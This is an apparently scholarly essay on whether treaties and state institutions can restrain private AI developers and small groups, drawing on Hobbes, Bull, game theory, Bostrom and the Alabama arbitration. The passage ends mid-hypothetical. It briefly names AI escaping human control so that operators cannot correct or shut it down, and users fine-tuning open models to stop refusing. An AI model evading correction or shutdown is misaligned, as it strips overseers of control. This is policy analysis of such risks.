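# Whether Interstate Order Can Reach Firms and Individuals Developing Dangerous AI

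## Order without a world government, and whom it binds

Interstate order is the set of rules, habits and institutions through which states restrain one another without a world government or police force to compel them. Under it, nearly two hundred states sign treaties, exchange ambassadors and mostly respect one another's borders. A treaty binds the governments that sign it, but it is not obvious how far it binds anyone else. This uncertainty bears on whether states could also restrain dangerous artificial intelligence by agreement, as some writers infer. Most leading AI developers are private firms, and anyone who holds a finished AI model can copy it like any other computer file.

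Three dangers are at issue here. An AI system might help someone make a weapon that kills on a mass scale, for example by supplying the practical know-how that a would-be maker of a pathogen lacks. It might carry out cyberattacks large enough to disable hospitals, banks or power grids across a country. Or it might escape human control, so that its operators can neither correct it nor shut it down. A well-meaning developer could cause such a loss of control by mistake. Writers on AI governance often include more harms. Coeckelbergh (2024), in *The case for global governance of AI*, also counts loss of privacy, bias, lost jobs and environmental damage. Those harms mostly build up through wide use, whereas a single developer or user might cause any of the first three.

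### Hobbes and the common power

The demand for one authority over AI is modelled on Hobbes's argument in *Leviathan* (1651). Chapter 13 describes how people would live without a government. Hobbes argues that they are roughly equal in the respect that matters most, because the weakest can kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining with others. Equal ability gives them equal hope of getting what they want, so two people who want a thing that only one of them can have become enemies. Each knows that the other may attack, so it is reasonable for each to strike first. Even someone content with modest holdings cannot rely on defence alone, because others enjoy conquest and will grow stronger in the meantime.

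Hobbes called this mutual distrust "diffidence" and listed it with competition for gain and the pursuit of glory as a cause of quarrel. War, in his sense, is a lasting tendency to fight, even when no one is fighting, just as bad weather is a tendency to rain over many days rather than a single shower. While it lasts, nobody can count on keeping what they make, so there is no farming, trade, building or learning, and life is short and frightened.

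Hobbes argues in chapter 17 that promises do not cure this, since "covenants, without the sword, are but words". Small alliances also fail, because a slight addition to the other side can overturn them, and temporary ones dissolve once the common enemy has gone. His remedy is a common power, created when every person agrees with every other to hand the right of governing himself to one man or one assembly. Fear of that sovereign's punishment then makes it safe to keep one's word.

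Hobbes also noticed that sovereigns live without a common power over them. He compared kings to gladiators, facing each other with forts and guns on their frontiers and spies in their neighbours' countries. But he wrote that this does not produce the misery of individuals living without law, because kings protect their subjects' work, including farming and trade.

The Australian international relations theorist Hedley Bull emphasised this remark in *Hobbes and the International Anarchy* (1981). Hobbes never proposed a contract among sovereigns, and Bull doubted that his premises required one, because people form commonwealths partly for defence against outsiders and mankind as a whole has no outsiders to fear. Bull also thought the comparison between states and persons was weak. A person sleeps, falls ill and can die of one blow, whereas a state can keep a guard awake at all hours, and its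 wars, as the military theorist Clausewitz observed, are a series of blows with time between them to reconsider. Great powers are also less vulnerable than small ones. Bull argued that even the spread of nuclear weapons had not made states equally vulnerable, and that mutual fear had frozen the nuclear powers in their posture instead of driving them towards a world government.

Not everyone finds Hobbes consistent here. In *The Domestic Analogy Revisited*, Grewal quotes a dilemma from another scholar, Williams. If states resemble Hobbes's individuals, they ought to contract for an international Leviathan. If states could never trust one another enough to do that, it is hard to see how the individuals did. Grewal reports that realists, who see world politics as a struggle among states for survival, generally answer that a global coercive authority is conceivable but infeasible, at least as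 a permanent arrangement.

In Hobbes's remark on kings, subjects escape the misery because their own sovereign keeps order at home. That condition is the important part for AI. If some technology let a private group do as much damage as an army, the weakest could again kill the strongest, and peace between governments would not protect people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has built a hypothesis on that possibility. How far it applies to AI depends on how many people can obtain dangerous systems, and how soon.

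### Bull's society of states

Bull's best-known answer to Hobbes is an earlier book, *The Anarchical Society* (1977), the central text of the English School, whose members hold that states form a society with shared rules even though nobody governs them. *Re-evaluating the Contribution and Legacy of Hedley Bull* (Maione de Souza, 2008) explains how such a society differs from a system. States form an international *system* when they have enough contact that each must allow for what the others do. They form an international *society* when they also recognise that they share some interests and values, regard themselves as "bound by a common set of rules" in their dealings, and help maintain shared institutions. Two empires that met only in border raids would form a system but not a society.

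By an institution Bull did not mean an organisation with a headquarters. He meant "a set of habits and practices shaped towards the realisation of common goals", in a passage that Buzan (2004), in *The primary institutions of international society*, quotes, and he named five:

- The balance of power is the practice of preventing any one state from growing strong enough to dictate to the rest.
- International law is the body of rules that states accept as binding in their dealings with one another.
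- Diplomacy is the conduct of those dealings through official envoys, whose immunity allows even enemies to go on talking.
- War counts as an institution because states recognise rules about who may wage it and how, and sometimes use it to enforce other rules.
- Great-power management is the part that the strongest states play in containing their own quarrels and steering the affairs of weaker ones.

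Great-power management is the vaguest of these, and its practical meaning is hard to see, according to an essay published by E-International Relations. The balance of power is easier to misread. Bull counted it as an institution only because statesmen understand it and deliberately maintain it, which means they can also let it lapse. For the realist Kenneth Waltz, by contrast, balances form whether or not states want them.

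Hall (2012), in *Taming the Anarchical Society*, describes Bull's logic as "Hobbes minus Leviathan". Bull kept Hobbes's passage from disorder to rules but dropped the enforcer, and Hall complains that he then gave barely three pages to how states make, interpret and enforce their rules. The complaint is fair about Bull's explanation, but less fair about the fact he wanted to explain, which is that states usually obey rules without an enforcer. Even Waltz, quoted by Maione de Souza, granted that states obey most international law most of the time, though strong ones bend or break it when they choose. Bull thought states obey so often because they so often judge it to be in their interest, but he did not think the resulting order was secure.

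### Why self-interested states keep agreements

Institutionalism, which Buzan discusses as regime theory, explains that interest more exactly. Institutionalists assume that each state looks after itself, and they ask when such states would still keep a bargain. Their main answer is that states have to deal with each other again. A government that cheats this year may gain by it, but the others can withdraw their own cooperation for years afterwards, and the prospect of that loss can hold it to its word. Institutions strengthen this incentive by settling in advance what counts as a breach, gathering information on who has committed one, and giving states a regular occasion to reward and retaliate. Buzan contrasts such arrangements, which states design for a purpose such as arms control or fishing, with Bull's institutions, which grew up over centuries and help to define what a state is.

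A toy example with invented numbers shows how two states can keep an agreement without a world government to enforce it. Each year, both states decide whether to keep a limit on some weapon. If both keep it, each gains 3; if both break it, each gains 1; if only one breaks it, it gains 5 and the other gains nothing. In a single year, a state gains more by breaking the limit, whatever the other does. But suppose the game continues indefinitely, and each state keeps the limit until it catches the other cheating, then breaks it every year after that. A state that cheats and is caught at once gets 5 in the first year and 1 a year afterwards, while a state that keeps the limit gets 3 every year. Let *w* be the weight a state gives to next year's gains relative to this year's. Over time, keeping the limit is worth at least as much as cheating whenever *w* is at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), which is one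 half.

Slow detection weakens the result. A cheat who collects 5 every year until discovery comes out ahead if *w*, raised to the number of years the cheating stays hidden, is less than one half. At *w* = 0.9, that takes seven years (0.9 to the sixth power is 0.53, and to the seventh 0.48). Inspection therefore need not be quick or flawless to sustain this bargain, as long as it exposes cheating before that threshold is reached.

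The argument fails if there is no next round, or if the players know which round is the last. In the last round nobody has anything to lose by cheating, everyone foresees this in the round before, and cooperation unravels back to the start. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind, in which programs built on language models played a repeated security game.̶ 

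In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), every observed game with a known end produced conflict. When the language models could send messages, their reasoning shifted towards reciprocity and trust. The models were trained on a good deal of game theory, so the result is better evidence that the logic is consistent than that governments follow it.

### The same answers applied to AI

In Coeckelbergh's account of the Leviathan argument, nations left to themselves might race to build AI without regard to safety or accountability, much as Hobbes's individuals arm against each other, and a global authority could restrain them. He replies that the situation may be less bleak, since national and even supranational regulation already exists. To those who call global rules unrealistic, he points to what states have agreed on aviation and nuclear technology. Bull would have recognised this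 reasoning, since states made those agreements without a world government to force them. Coeckelbergh still wants global governance, on the moral ground that regulating AI only in some places leaves people elsewhere unprotected, but he does not think it has to take the form of a world state.

Institutionalist reasoning is more common in work on AI treaties. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on verifying AI restraint, cites one of the school's classic articles, "Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy". The usual objection is that a state would cheat to win the AI race. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) answers that verification makes it harder for a cheat to build a large lead, which lowers the expected gain from cheating. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) adds that verification could be far from perfect, because a race to superintelligence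 would be so dangerous for the racers themselves that even moderate trust should keep them out of it. That reply depends on governments seeing the danger, since a government that expected to win safely and permanently would have no later round to worry about.

All these arguments treat states as the players. *The Manhattan Trap* mentions malicious use by non-state actors in a footnote, as another possible reason to want strong verification. This focus on states extends beyond AI. In *Revisiting World Society*, Buzan (2017) describes present international society as a hierarchy in which states rank above people and all non-state actors. He sketches an alternative in which firms and individuals would have rights and duties directly under international law, but sees little sign that it is emerging.

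Companies and civil society groups attend diplomatic meetings on AI, but *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds that states still decide the agenda, the terms of agreements and how to carry them out. *The AI Power Paradox* urges governments to move past traditional ideas of sovereignty and include technology companies in negotiations. Taking part would not by itself place a company under any duty, and the companies that joined would be those that governments can already find. For now, a treaty reaches a private developer only through its host state, the state where the developer works and whose law governs that work.

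### Models, weights and private developers

How easily a host state can do its part depends on what it has to control. A present-day AI model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions or even trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights through training. They repeatedly run huge quantities of text, images or other data through the model, measure how far its outputs miss the target, and adjust the weights slightly to reduce the error. Further training gets the model to follow instructions and refuse certain requests. Training the most capable models takes large numbers of specialised chips running for weeks or months.

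A trained AI model is a file of numbers called weights. A trillion weights stored at one byte each take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A developer that keeps the file on its own servers and lets customers send in questions can watch for misuse, cut off a customer or withdraw the model. The developer can instead publish the weights, which is called an open-weight release. Anyone can then download the model and run it on their own or rented machines, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Users can also alter the model, including by training it further so that it no longer refuses requests.

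"Private developer" covers people in very different positions. Frontier developers are the few firms that train the most capable models, including OpenAI and Google. They have offices, payrolls and enormous data centres, so a government that wants to regulate them can at least find them. Large firms can still be dangerous, because a system that escapes control might well appear first in their laboratories.

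Publishers of open weights can be large and visible, and a government can regulate them until they release a model. After that, it has to deal with the users, who may live in any country and are mostly students, researchers and businesses with ordinary purposes. New rules for publishers do nothing about models they have already released.

Small groups and individuals are the hardest to reach. A terrorist cell, a criminal gang or one person acting alone can use a downloaded or stolen model instead of training one from scratch. Such people hide, and a few of them do not fear punishment or death, so the threats that Hobbes's sovereign relies on would not deter them. The prospect of losing future cooperation also does not restrain a group that plans to act only once.

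### Unwilling and unable states

A host state may be unwilling to restrain a developer. It may want the tax revenue or the military advantage, believe the developer's claim that the danger is exaggerated, or fear that a rival's firms would pull ahead, which is Hobbes's diffidence again. An unable state has tried to restrain developers, perhaps by passing a law and setting up an office, but it lacks the trained inspectors, the money or the technical means to find out who is running what. One government can be unwilling towards one developer and unable towards another. It might choose not to require a licence from a national champion whose location it knows, and have no way of detecting a downloaded model running in somebody's flat.

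Other states need different tools for unwilling governments and unable ones. They can threaten an unwilling government with sanctions, or offer to restrain their own firms if it restrains its own. The institutionalists' reasoning applies to this bargain as it does to any other. A government that is unable to find a server needs equipment, training and shared intelligence rather than threats, and for some kinds of private developer even the richest governments may not have enough of these. It can be hard to tell from abroad whether a government is unwilling or unable, and an unwilling one has an incentive to claim that it is unable.

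## The argument that private developers escape and only a global sovereign can stop them

Interstate order could fail to restrain dangerous AI even if every government kept its agreements. The Leviathan argument that Coeckelbergh describes starts from nations racing one another, but another version starts from private developers. States restrain each other through threats, bargaining and shaming, which work only on a target that others can find and that has something to lose. A small group with a dangerous model may be impossible to find and have little to lose. The state where it operates might stop it, but there are nearly two hundred states, some are unwilling or unable to act, and a single failure could be enough for a catastrophe. On this view, people are safe only if one authority can enforce its law on everyone in the world.

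How good the argument is depends on what each of the usual restraints needs from its target, and on which private developers have it.

### Deterrence

Deterrence is the threat of a loss large enough to outweigh a gain. Someone who weighs only expected gains and losses will hold back if

*p* × *L* > *G*

where *G* is the gain from breaking a rule, *p* is the chance of getting caught and *L* is the loss that follows. Suppose a company expects to make $10 billion by releasing a forbidden model and puts its chance of getting caught at one in five. The threatened loss then has to exceed $50 billion.

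A frontier developer is a fairly good target for such threats because it is easy to find, has money to lose, and is run by executives who fear prison. But a company cannot lose more than it has. If the firm in the example is worth $30 billion, no fine will deter it at those odds, and the government has to raise the chance of detection above one in three or threaten the executives personally. Deterrence also does little to prevent honest mistakes, because a developer that feels sure its system is safe does not expect a penalty. After a real loss of control, there might be nobody left to impose one.

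For an anonymous group, *p* may be close to zero, because the group can run a downloaded model on its own machines without telling anyone. Fines do little to deter people without money, though prison might. Some people would cause great destruction even if it killed them. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom calls them the "apocalyptic residual" and points out that with a sufficiently destructive technology, deterrence would be inadequate even if every one of them were certain to be caught.

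### Reciprocity and the length of the game

Reciprocity means answering cooperation with cooperation and cheating with cheating. Game theorists call the earlier example of two states limiting a weapon a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and label its payoffs *R* (the reward for cooperating, 3), *T* (the temptation to cheat, 5) and *P* (the punishment afterwards, 1). With *w* again as the weight on next year's gains, keeping the limit indefinitely is worth *R*/(1 − *w*) and cheating is worth *T* + *wP*/(1 − *w*). Cooperation therefore holds if

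*w* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*)

which gives the same threshold of one half as before.

The weight *w*, or discount factor, combines patience with the chance that there will be a next year. A firm in a winner-take-all race can fall below the threshold even if its managers are patient. Suppose they value next year's profit at nine-tenths of this year's, but see an even chance that a rival will win within the year and leave them with nothing. Then *w* is 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45, which is below the threshold, so cheating is more profitable. A bigger prize raises the threshold: if a lone cheat gains 50 instead of 5, it becomes 47/49, or about 0.96. And if winning lets the cheat collect 5 every year with no retaliation, cheating is more profitable than settling for 3, however patient the firm is.

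Bostrom describes such a race in a note on machine superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Competition could force the leading developer to choose between launching its system before it is safe and losing the lead to someone willing to take greater risks. A government laboratory could face the same choice, so this weakness of reciprocity is not limited to private developers.

It is hard to say how far ahead firms look. In *Oligarchic sovereignty* (Atal, Taggart and colleagues, 2025), a set of short essays on the political power of technology billionaires, the political scientist Daniel Drezner points out that none of the ten largest companies by market value in 1980 was still in the top ten in 2025, whereas the equivalent lists of national economies overlap by 80 per cent. This is weak evidence that firms have short futures, because a company can drop off the list and stay in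 business. Drezner also thinks that many technology founders believe they look further ahead than governments do, and some are spending heavily on research to prolong their own lives. But a long view helps cooperation only if the founder expects to go on dealing with the same partners. If a founder thinks the first company to build superintelligence will shape everything afterwards, expecting a longer future makes being first more valuable.

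A group that plans to act once has a *w* of zero, so it compares 5 now with 3 now and cheats. It would be a poor partner for other reasons too. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, notes that reciprocity depends on "recognition and control capabilities", roughly the ability to tell cooperation from cheating and respond in kind. Nobody can retaliate against a cheat they cannot identify. Axelrod and Keohane's *Achieving Cooperation under Anarchy* (1985) lists the number of players among the main influences on cooperation, along with shared interests and the prospect of future dealings. Thousands of strangers with copies of one model cannot watch each other as closely as two governments can, and a government that withdrew its cooperation to punish one cheat among them would mostly hurt the others.

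### Reputation, diplomacy and pressure from great powers

Companies have reputations because they have lasting names and partners who care what those names stand for, and their customers can sometimes hurt them when courts cannot. In the collection by Atal and colleagues, Erin Lockwood describes the 2025 boycott of Tesla, Elon Musk's car company, in protest against his role in the US government. By early April, Tesla's shares had fallen by nearly half from their December peak, and analysts at JPMorgan partly blamed Musk's government job. Lockwood still considers the boycott a weak weapon, because much of the harm the protesters objected to had already happened.

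An anonymous group can escape a bad reputation by changing its name. The researcher Michael Nielsen notes a similar problem with financial penalties. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) suggests taxing AI companies for the harm they cause, including harm from models they have released openly, but concedes in a footnote that the tax works less well for projects run by unfunded and perhaps anonymous groups. Nielsen expects such projects to do substantial harm and treats them as a separate problem.

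Diplomacy requires a counterpart whose promises bind the people they represent. Large technology firms come close to meeting this condition, although no state formally recognises them. Musk has met several heads of state, and Lockwood recounts that a US under secretary of defence telephoned him directly during a 2022 dispute over the Ukrainian army's access to his Starlink satellites. A chief executive can promise to delay a release and make sure the company does so. People who merely hold copies of the same model have no one who can make promises on behalf of the whole group.

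Great-power management, as Bull called it, should work well on frontier developers because they are concentrated in a few countries and need their governments' goodwill. Jack Taggart and Seth Schindler, also writing in the collection by Atal and colleagues, argue that rivalry between the United States and China has made technology firms more dependent on national governments. Apple tried to stay on good terms with both sides, and the Trump administration reprimanded it for not moving its supply chain to the United States. The great powers can act against a hidden group only by pressuring the government of the country where it works, if they know which country that is. Pressure achieves nothing if that government is unable to stop the group.

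Large firms therefore do not escape these restraints merely by being private. In one respect they are easier to restrain than states, since police can arrest a company's directors but no state can safely arrest another's cabinet. The argument is stronger for the race between firms, where winning may be worth more than any future cooperation, and stronger still for small hidden groups, which lack nearly everything the restraints depend on.

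### Decisions made inside firms

A company can be within a government's reach and still do as it likes. Simon Chesterman, an international lawyer in Singapore, has written two essays about this problem. One of them, *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025), suggests that the most important divide in AI may be between public and private power, more than between East and West or North and South. Universities once led the underlying research, but in 2022 companies released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford University's AI Index tracked. Users have an interest in restraining these companies but hardly any leverage over them, while the companies, which could restrain themselves, have no interest in doing so if it means lower profits.

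Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, adds that private firms make many of the most important decisions about frontier AI: what to build, how fast, with what safeguards, and when to release it. The essay's example is the Global Digital Compact, which UN member states adopted in 2024. In it, the states commit to several actions by 2030, including ensuring that their laws on digital technology comply with international law, but they only "call on" technology companies and developers to respect human rights. Chesterman notes that the UN General Assembly's first resolution on regulating AI, adopted in March 2024, similarly only "encourages" the private sector to obey the laws that apply to it.

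This wording is weaker evidence than it looks. International agreements usually leave each government to bind companies through its own laws, so one would expect firm language for states and polite language for firms. This approach fails if governments then pass no laws, and Chesterman thinks that is largely what has happened outside the European Union, because states fear losing a competitive advantage or driving innovation elsewhere. Such fears would make a state unwilling to regulate the firms it hosts, but they do not show that it lacks the power to do so.

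Chesterman does not call for a world state either. In the 2025 essay, he considers breaking up companies that are too big to regulate, and notes that China has already done this to some of its own, splitting the e-commerce company Alibaba into six. The 2026 version, *Silicon Sovereigns*, adds nationalisation, with the East India Company as the precedent. He writes that the company controlled half of global trade in the early nineteenth century and had its own army. After the Indian Rebellion of 1857, the British government decided that such power should not stay in private hands. An 1858 act dissolved the company and transferred its territories and armies to the Crown.

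The case counts against the idea that a firm can outgrow every state, although it took a rebellion to make Britain act. Chesterman thinks major changes to global institutions also need a crisis, noting that the League of Nations followed the First World War and the United Nations followed the Second. Both essays favour stronger global institutions but find no appetite among governments even for an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites. According to Chesterman, states still have formidable powers over markets, infrastructure, companies and strategic inputs such as chips.

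### Easy nukes and Hobbes's equality

The important question about hidden groups is how much damage they could do. Bostrom compares invention to pulling balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), and a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade.

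The semi-anarchic default condition has three parts:

- States have limited capacity for preventive policing. They cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to stop every individual or small group from doing something that more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes.
- The world has limited capacity for global governance, with no dependable way to solve problems of coordination among states when vital security interests are at stake.
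- People and states have diverse motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few belong to the apocalyptic residual.

In Bostrom's main thought experiment, "easy nukes", the physicist Leo Szilard discovers in 1933 that anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Szilard cannot persuade other physicists to keep quiet without explaining why, and explaining spreads the secret. If the US government bans nuclear physics outside secure laboratories, dismissed students work out why, employees leak the secret, and scientists abroad make the discovery themselves. Governments cannot confiscate all the world's glass, metal and batteries either. In reality, a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. That difficulty has helped treaties limit nuclear weapons to nine states and, as far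 as anyone knows, keep them out of private hands. Bostrom attributes this difficulty to luck, since nobody in 1933 could have known that bombs would be hard to make.

This scenario depends mainly on how many people would use such a weapon. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would do so and could not be deterred. In a world of eight billion people, that is over 8,000. They would not need to coordinate, because hundreds of separate attacks on different cities would be enough to devastate civilisation.

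A technology can also be dangerous without being so easy to use. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. But if they could make a pathogen that killed billions from a single release, civilisation would probably last no more than a few years. An AI model that supplied the missing know-how for a pathogen would bring the world closer to the second case. Bostrom mentions AI mainly as a cause of races between powerful actors, so applying his reasoning to downloaded models goes a step beyond his paper.

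If destruction did become this easy, Hobbes's premise that the weakest can kill the strongest would hold again, this time on a world scale. Bull's reply that states are less fragile than people assumes an attacker with an army, whose preparations a guard might notice. A single person with a pathogen gives no such warning and could kill more people in a few weeks than most wars do in years. Hobbes found anarchy among kings bearable because there was order at home, but that order would not protect people from a pathogen released on another continent. Bostrom similarly argues in a note that the present world is anarchic "at the bottom" as well as at the top, because even well-run states fail to prevent every murder, and that the consequences would be far worse if murderers had far more destructive tools.

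The economist Robin Hanson doubts that small groups are becoming able to do more damage. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a blog post about Bostrom's paper, Hanson (2018) notes that many people in technology say this is happening with guns, germs, computers and so on, but that nobody has produced a data series showing it. The post quotes Anders Sandberg, who studies catastrophic risks and had compared weapons by a standard index of lethality. The index rises steeply through history, up to the hydrogen bomb. But an AK-47 rifle and a nuclear weapon are about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do.

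This is a fair challenge to anyone who thinks the record already shows the danger. But the evidence is from 2018 or earlier, before the AI models now in use, and a flat trend would not rule out a sudden jump. The history of explosives gave no sign that an atomic bomb would work, and Nielsen recalls that Admiral William Leahy, a senior US military adviser who had taught physics and chemistry, insisted that it would never go off.

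On the other side, Nielsen also argues that nobody can test the hypothesis in the usual way, because it concerns all possible future technologies, and even one disaster would not show that disaster had been nearly inevitable. A technology's danger also depends on what else is in place. Fire, for example, is a much smaller threat to a city that has fire engines and building codes. Nielsen sets out a rival "Friendly World Hypothesis", on which such capabilities are extremely unlikely to appear even without new controls, and treats the two hypotheses as ends of a scale. He assumed for most of his life that the world was friendly, but now takes the alternative seriously. Bostrom says it is an open question whether the original hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

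### From vulnerability to a world authority

Even if the hypothesis is true, it does not by itself show that a global sovereign is needed. Bostrom distinguishes between better preventive policing, which would stop individuals and small groups, and better global governance, which would stop states from harming each other or refusing to cooperate. States could in principle build the policing themselves. Some dangers would need only one of these remedies, but both become necessary if individuals can do the damage and some governments decline to prevent it. Bostrom imagines a biological weapon that could kill billions in one malicious use. A state that refused to monitor its citizens closely, perhaps out of respect for their privacy, would endanger everyone else, much as a failed state does when it shelters pirates or terrorists. Other states would need some way to make it comply.

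Bostrom says the hypothesis gives a *pro tanto* reason for much stronger policing and global governance, meaning a reason that others may outweigh. Its strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He does not judge whether the overall case for these measures outweighs the case against them, and he says almost nothing about their drawbacks because he thinks people already know them well.

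Hanson objects to that omission. Research has found many problems with more governance as well as many advantages, so someone who looks for new benefits in extreme future cases should look for new harms there too. He also cites the lawyers' warning that bad cases make bad law. Extreme, improbable stories can support more government or less, and weighing them against each other may be very hard. Nielsen thinks people should be extremely hesitant to accept the proposed remedy, which in its full form would have the state watch everyone in real time. He suspects there are other solutions but does not say which looks most promising.

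The claim that only a global sovereign can stop private developers is also stronger than anything Bostrom defends. The governance he has in mind would have to prevent the worst coordination failures, but it could leave states free to disagree about most other things. It might come from powerful multilateral institutions or from one superpower strong enough to impose its will in an emergency. He suggests that efforts to reduce the danger might begin with partial measures, such as checks on laboratory staff and better tracking of dangerous materials, but warns that these would cover only some cases.

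A world authority would still need inspectors, police and informants in each country to find a hidden group. If these were no better than the ones states have today, the group would be no easier to find. The case for a global sovereign therefore depends on the claim that too many national governments cannot or will not police their own territory well enough, even with pressure and help from other states.

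## The argument that states can carry international rules to everyone on their territory

Governments have long policed private people on one another's behalf. A treaty can require each member to pass a law, which national police and courts then apply to everyone in the country. If national authorities do this well enough, nobody needs a world police force. The best historical evidence for this view concerns private warfare, which governments tolerated, and often paid for, until the nineteenth century.

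### How states ended private warfare

Thomson (1994), in *Mercenaries, Pirates, and Sovereigns*, asks how states became the only bodies that may lawfully send armed forces abroad. In the six centuries before 1900, many private groups also used force abroad. Privateers were privately owned warships that a government licensed to capture enemy merchant ships for profit. Mercenaries sold their services to foreign rulers. Trading companies had their own forts and fleets, and sometimes used them against their own country's forces. For example, when two Royal Navy ships arrived to spend a winter on Hudson Bay in the 1740s, the Hudson's Bay Company's local manager fired a volley across their bows.

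Privateers were useful in war but hard to control. They attacked neutral ships and sometimes those of their own country, and many turned to piracy in peacetime until governments licensed them again for the next war. As long as governments licensed raiders, they could not agree on which ones were criminals.

The main European powers ended privateering in 1856, in a declaration attached to the treaty that closed the Crimean War. Thomson describes this Declaration of Paris as a bargain. Britain had the most merchant shipping, so privateers could hurt it most, and Lord Palmerston, the prime minister, told Queen Victoria that the Royal Navy could do anything privateers did. Weaker naval powers, which were usually neutral in Britain's wars, wanted Britain to stop seizing enemy goods from neutral ships. Count Walewski, who presided over the congress, combined the two demands and required states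 to accept all the terms or none. By March 1858, 42 of the 46 other states invited had joined.

The United States refused to accept the ban on privateers because it wanted a rule protecting all private property at sea except contraband. It became willing to accept the ban during its Civil War (1861–65), when the Confederacy, the breakaway southern states, began to license privateers. Britain and France had already recognised the Confederacy as a party to a war, so Washington could not get them to treat its privateers as pirates. In the Spanish-American War of 1898, neither side used privateers, although neither had accepted the ban.

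Restrictions on mercenaries spread without any general treaty. In 1793 a French diplomat in Charleston recruited Americans to attack British shipping, and Britain protested. The US government prosecuted one of the recruits, Gideon Henfield, but a jury acquitted him. Congress then passed the Neutrality Act of 1794, which made it a crime on American soil to enlist in a foreign force or launch a private military expedition against a friendly state. Forty-nine countries had similar permanent laws by 1938.

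Thomson argues that governments passed these laws partly because the laws increased their power over their own people. Other governments demanded that a ruler control his subjects, and by complying he gained sole authority to decide when they fought. A wish to stay out of wars does not fully explain the laws, since Thomson finds that only two of twenty Latin American states passed theirs while a war was under way in the region. Moral objections to private violence played little part.

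The process took at least three hundred years by Thomson's estimate, and it was never complete. In the 1980s, eighteen states still had foreigners in their regular armies. Percy's *Mercenaries* (2007) describes the international law on mercenaries as notoriously flawed, even though the social norm against them is strong.

Historians also disagree about how much the law achieved. Mabee (2009), in *Pirates, Privateers and the Political Economy of Private Violence*, argues that Thomson focuses too much on which violence was legitimate. Private raiding had flourished because merchants needed armed protection and rulers treated plunder as part of commerce. It declined as navies took over protecting shipping, trade monopolies weakened and industrial capitalism grew. If Mabee is right, governments outlawed privateering when it was already becoming less useful. AI is becoming more useful, so a similar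 ban would meet more resistance.

Privateers also depended on governments in a way that AI developers do not. Without licences, they were pirates with no legal claim to the ships they took, so governments could end the business by no longer issuing licences. Nobody needs a licence to run a downloaded model, so someone who misuses such a model is more like a pirate, whom a navy had to find and catch.

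The gain Thomson identifies might still appeal to governments, because a state that controlled the most dangerous AI systems would have more power over its citizens and less to fear from them. But a government that relies on private firms for its most capable AI has no substitute for them, whereas Britain could give up privateers because it had the Royal Navy. A state monopoly would also leave the state itself free to build dangerous systems, just as navies went on sinking merchant ships after 1856.

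### Due diligence and the *Alabama*

International law requires a state to exercise due diligence, which means taking reasonable steps to stop private people on its territory from harming other states. It does not usually hold the state responsible for everything those people do, and a government that took such steps has done its duty even if the harm happens anyway. The injured state has to enforce the rule itself, by protesting, demanding compensation, imposing lawful countermeasures or, if the other state agrees, going to a court or tribunal.

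The classic case arose from the American Civil War. The Confederacy had few shipyards, so its agents ordered ships in Britain, which was neutral. One ship left Liverpool without guns. Two other vessels from Britain brought its weapons to the Azores, where it became the Confederate cruiser *Alabama*. It captured and destroyed about seventy American merchant ships.

In 1871 the United States and Britain agreed to submit the American claims to five arbitrators. Their treaty set out rules for judging Britain's conduct. A neutral government had to use due diligence to prevent anyone from equipping a ship in its territory if it had reasonable ground to believe the ship would make war on a friendly power. It also had to try to stop such a ship from leaving, and to keep either side from using its ports as naval bases.

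In *The Geneva Award in the "Alabama" Claims* (1872), the arbitration tribunal found against Britain over the *Alabama* for several reasons. American diplomats had repeatedly warned Britain while the ship was under construction, but the government took no effective action in time. Its order to detain the ship came too late for officials to carry out. Its pursuit of the ship achieved nothing, and British colonies later let the *Alabama* into their ports instead of seizing it. The tribunal held that Britain could not excuse itself by pleading that its laws gave it too little power to act, and that the care it owed was "in exact proportion to the risks" its failure would create for the countries at war.

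The arbitrators held Britain responsible for only some of the raiders. One was the *Florida*, another Liverpool ship, even though a colonial court in Nassau had acquitted the vessel. The *Shenandoah* left London as a merchant ship called the *Sea King* and became a warship near Madeira, and the arbitrators agreed unanimously that Britain was not at fault up to that point. But the ship later called at Melbourne and secretly recruited men there. By three votes to two, the arbitrators held Britain liable for what it did after leaving Melbourne. They cleared Britain over six other ships and dropped the claims over five more for lack of evidence.

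The arbitrators also limited the damages. By three votes to two, they refused to make Britain pay for the American navy's pursuit of the raiders, because they could not separate that cost from the general cost of the war. They unanimously rejected compensation for future earnings as too uncertain. By four votes to one, they awarded $15.5 million in gold, and the British arbitrator refused to sign.

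Britain was the world's leading naval power, and no one could have forced it to attend. It had its own reasons to accept the rules, since with so many merchant ships it would suffer most if neutral shipyards armed raiders in a later war. The case therefore supports the institutionalists more than it supports the idea that courts can coerce great powers.

### A state that hosts a reckless AI developer

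Suppose a company in country A trains a model that can help people design pathogens. The company publishes the weights despite its testers' objections. A group in country B uses the model to make a pathogen, which kills people in country C, and C claims compensation from A.

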